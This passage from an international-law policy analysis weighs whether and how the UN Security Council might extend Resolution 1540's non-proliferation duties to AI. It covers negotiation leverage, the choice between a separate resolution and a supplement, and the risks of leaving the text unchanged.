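Still, a new resolution could change how Resolution 1540 is interpreted, even if it left the text alone. Under the International Court of Justice's Kosovo opinion, those interpreting a Council resolution may consider other Council resolutions on the same issue. Suppose China agreed to an AI duty on condition that the new resolution also declared that controls must never delay the transfer of technology for peaceful purposes. A government that wanted to relax its licensing of fermenters could cite that declaration in support. Sponsors would need to limit such concessions to AI, and a clause preserving the 2004 obligations would help only if it also covered how they are interpreted.

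### How bargaining could still link the two

Even with a carefully limited draft, a government that opposed the AI rule could retaliate in the Committee without attacking Resolution 1540 itself. It could object to the next programme of work, question a candidate for the Group of Experts, or refuse to let the experts attend a workshop. Members have done all this before for other reasons. This is the most plausible way in which adding AI could damage the 1540 system, and it would be hard to prove because members do not have to give the real reason for an objection.

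The risk would depend heavily on timing. In 2022 the negotiators had to finish by 30 November or let the mandate lapse, which gave every objector leverage. Those who wanted a stronger Committee accepted a weaker text partly because the alternative was no Committee. A supplementary resolution in 2027 or 2028 would have no such deadline and, as in 2016, the Committee would continue even if members rejected the proposal.

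The absence of a deadline also hurts sponsors, because a reluctant member could let the talks drag on for years without losing anything. If the talks lasted until 2032, AI would become part of the negotiations over renewing the Committee's mandate, and a permanent member could threaten to veto the renewal unless the sponsors dropped the AI provisions. Sponsors who care about the Committee would presumably give way. They would do better to withdraw a failing proposal well before 2032 and return to it after the renewal.

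Pakistan, which was on the Council for both the 2004 vote and the 2025 briefing, leaves at the end of 2026, so it will have no vote on a draft in 2027, while the five permanent members still will. Pakistan could still speak in an open debate and would probably repeat what it said about the Council legislating for the world.

### Would a separate resolution avoid the dispute?

A separate resolution would keep some of the arguments about AI out of the 1540 Committee. If the resolution had its own committee, a dispute over how to test AI models would delay that committee's programme of work but not the 1540 Committee's. If the draft failed, fewer people would see the failure as a judgment on Resolution 1540.

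But the same fifteen governments would negotiate a separate resolution. The United States has rejected global controls on AI, and nothing suggests it would object less to a duty on American companies if that duty came in a different resolution. A member that wanted to punish the sponsors could still do so in the 1540 Committee, since every Council member sits on it. The Council already bargains over the chairs of its committees as a package, so the committees are less separate than they appear on paper.

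The objection to the Council making law would probably be stronger against a separate, general resolution on AI than against a narrow supplement to Resolution 1540. In 2004 governments such as Algeria and the Philippines accepted Council lawmaking as an exception to fill a specific gap. Sponsors could present a narrow supplement as part of that exception, because it would deal with the same weapons and rely on the same finding of a threat to peace. Sponsors of a general AI resolution would have to ask for a new exception, in an area where definitions are even less settled than those India complained about.

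A separate resolution would therefore spare the Committee some disagreements in its daily work, but the dispute over the Council's authority would move to the new resolution and might grow. A separate resolution limited to terrorists and biological weapons would provoke less dispute over authority, but governments would ask why it needed to be separate.

### What happens if the Council does nothing

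Leaving the text as it is would avoid a difficult negotiation, but states would keep applying it to AI in different ways. One government might read paragraph 3 as covering careless AI companies while another read it as covering only listed goods, and the Committee could not overrule either.

The Council intended some variation in national rules. France explained in 2004 that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state free to choose its penalties and regulations. It does little harm if one country licenses AI models and another holds companies liable for the damage they cause. Disagreement about whether governments have a duty at all is more harmful, because a person looking for help with a pathogen can use a service based in a country that thinks it has none.

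Differences between national laws could also obstruct extradition, because many extradition treaties apply only to conduct that is a crime in both countries. Recklessly running a chatbot with its safeguards removed might be a crime where the victims lived but legal where the servers were. A common rule would remove one of the usual grounds for refusal, though it would not guarantee extradition.

South Africa foresaw this problem in 2004, predicting that without clear lists, states would end up with conflicting interpretations and many different control lists. India added that differences in national capacity would make the problem worse. Both were arguing against a vague resolution, but states have now had one for more than two decades, and the same reasoning supports clarifying it.

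There is still a decent case for waiting. AI systems change quickly, so a definition the Council adopted in 2027 might be outdated by 2029. If most of the countries with large AI companies passed similar laws in the meantime, they might settle the interpretation among themselves, and the Council could later adopt wording that had already worked. But waiting for national laws would take longest where they matter most, in countries that host or resell powerful models but have no plans to regulate them.

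Even without a Council decision, AI will gradually become part of the 1540 system through training material and national reports, so waiting would not prevent the mandate from expanding. A government worried about this expansion might reasonably prefer a short resolution that set limits on it.
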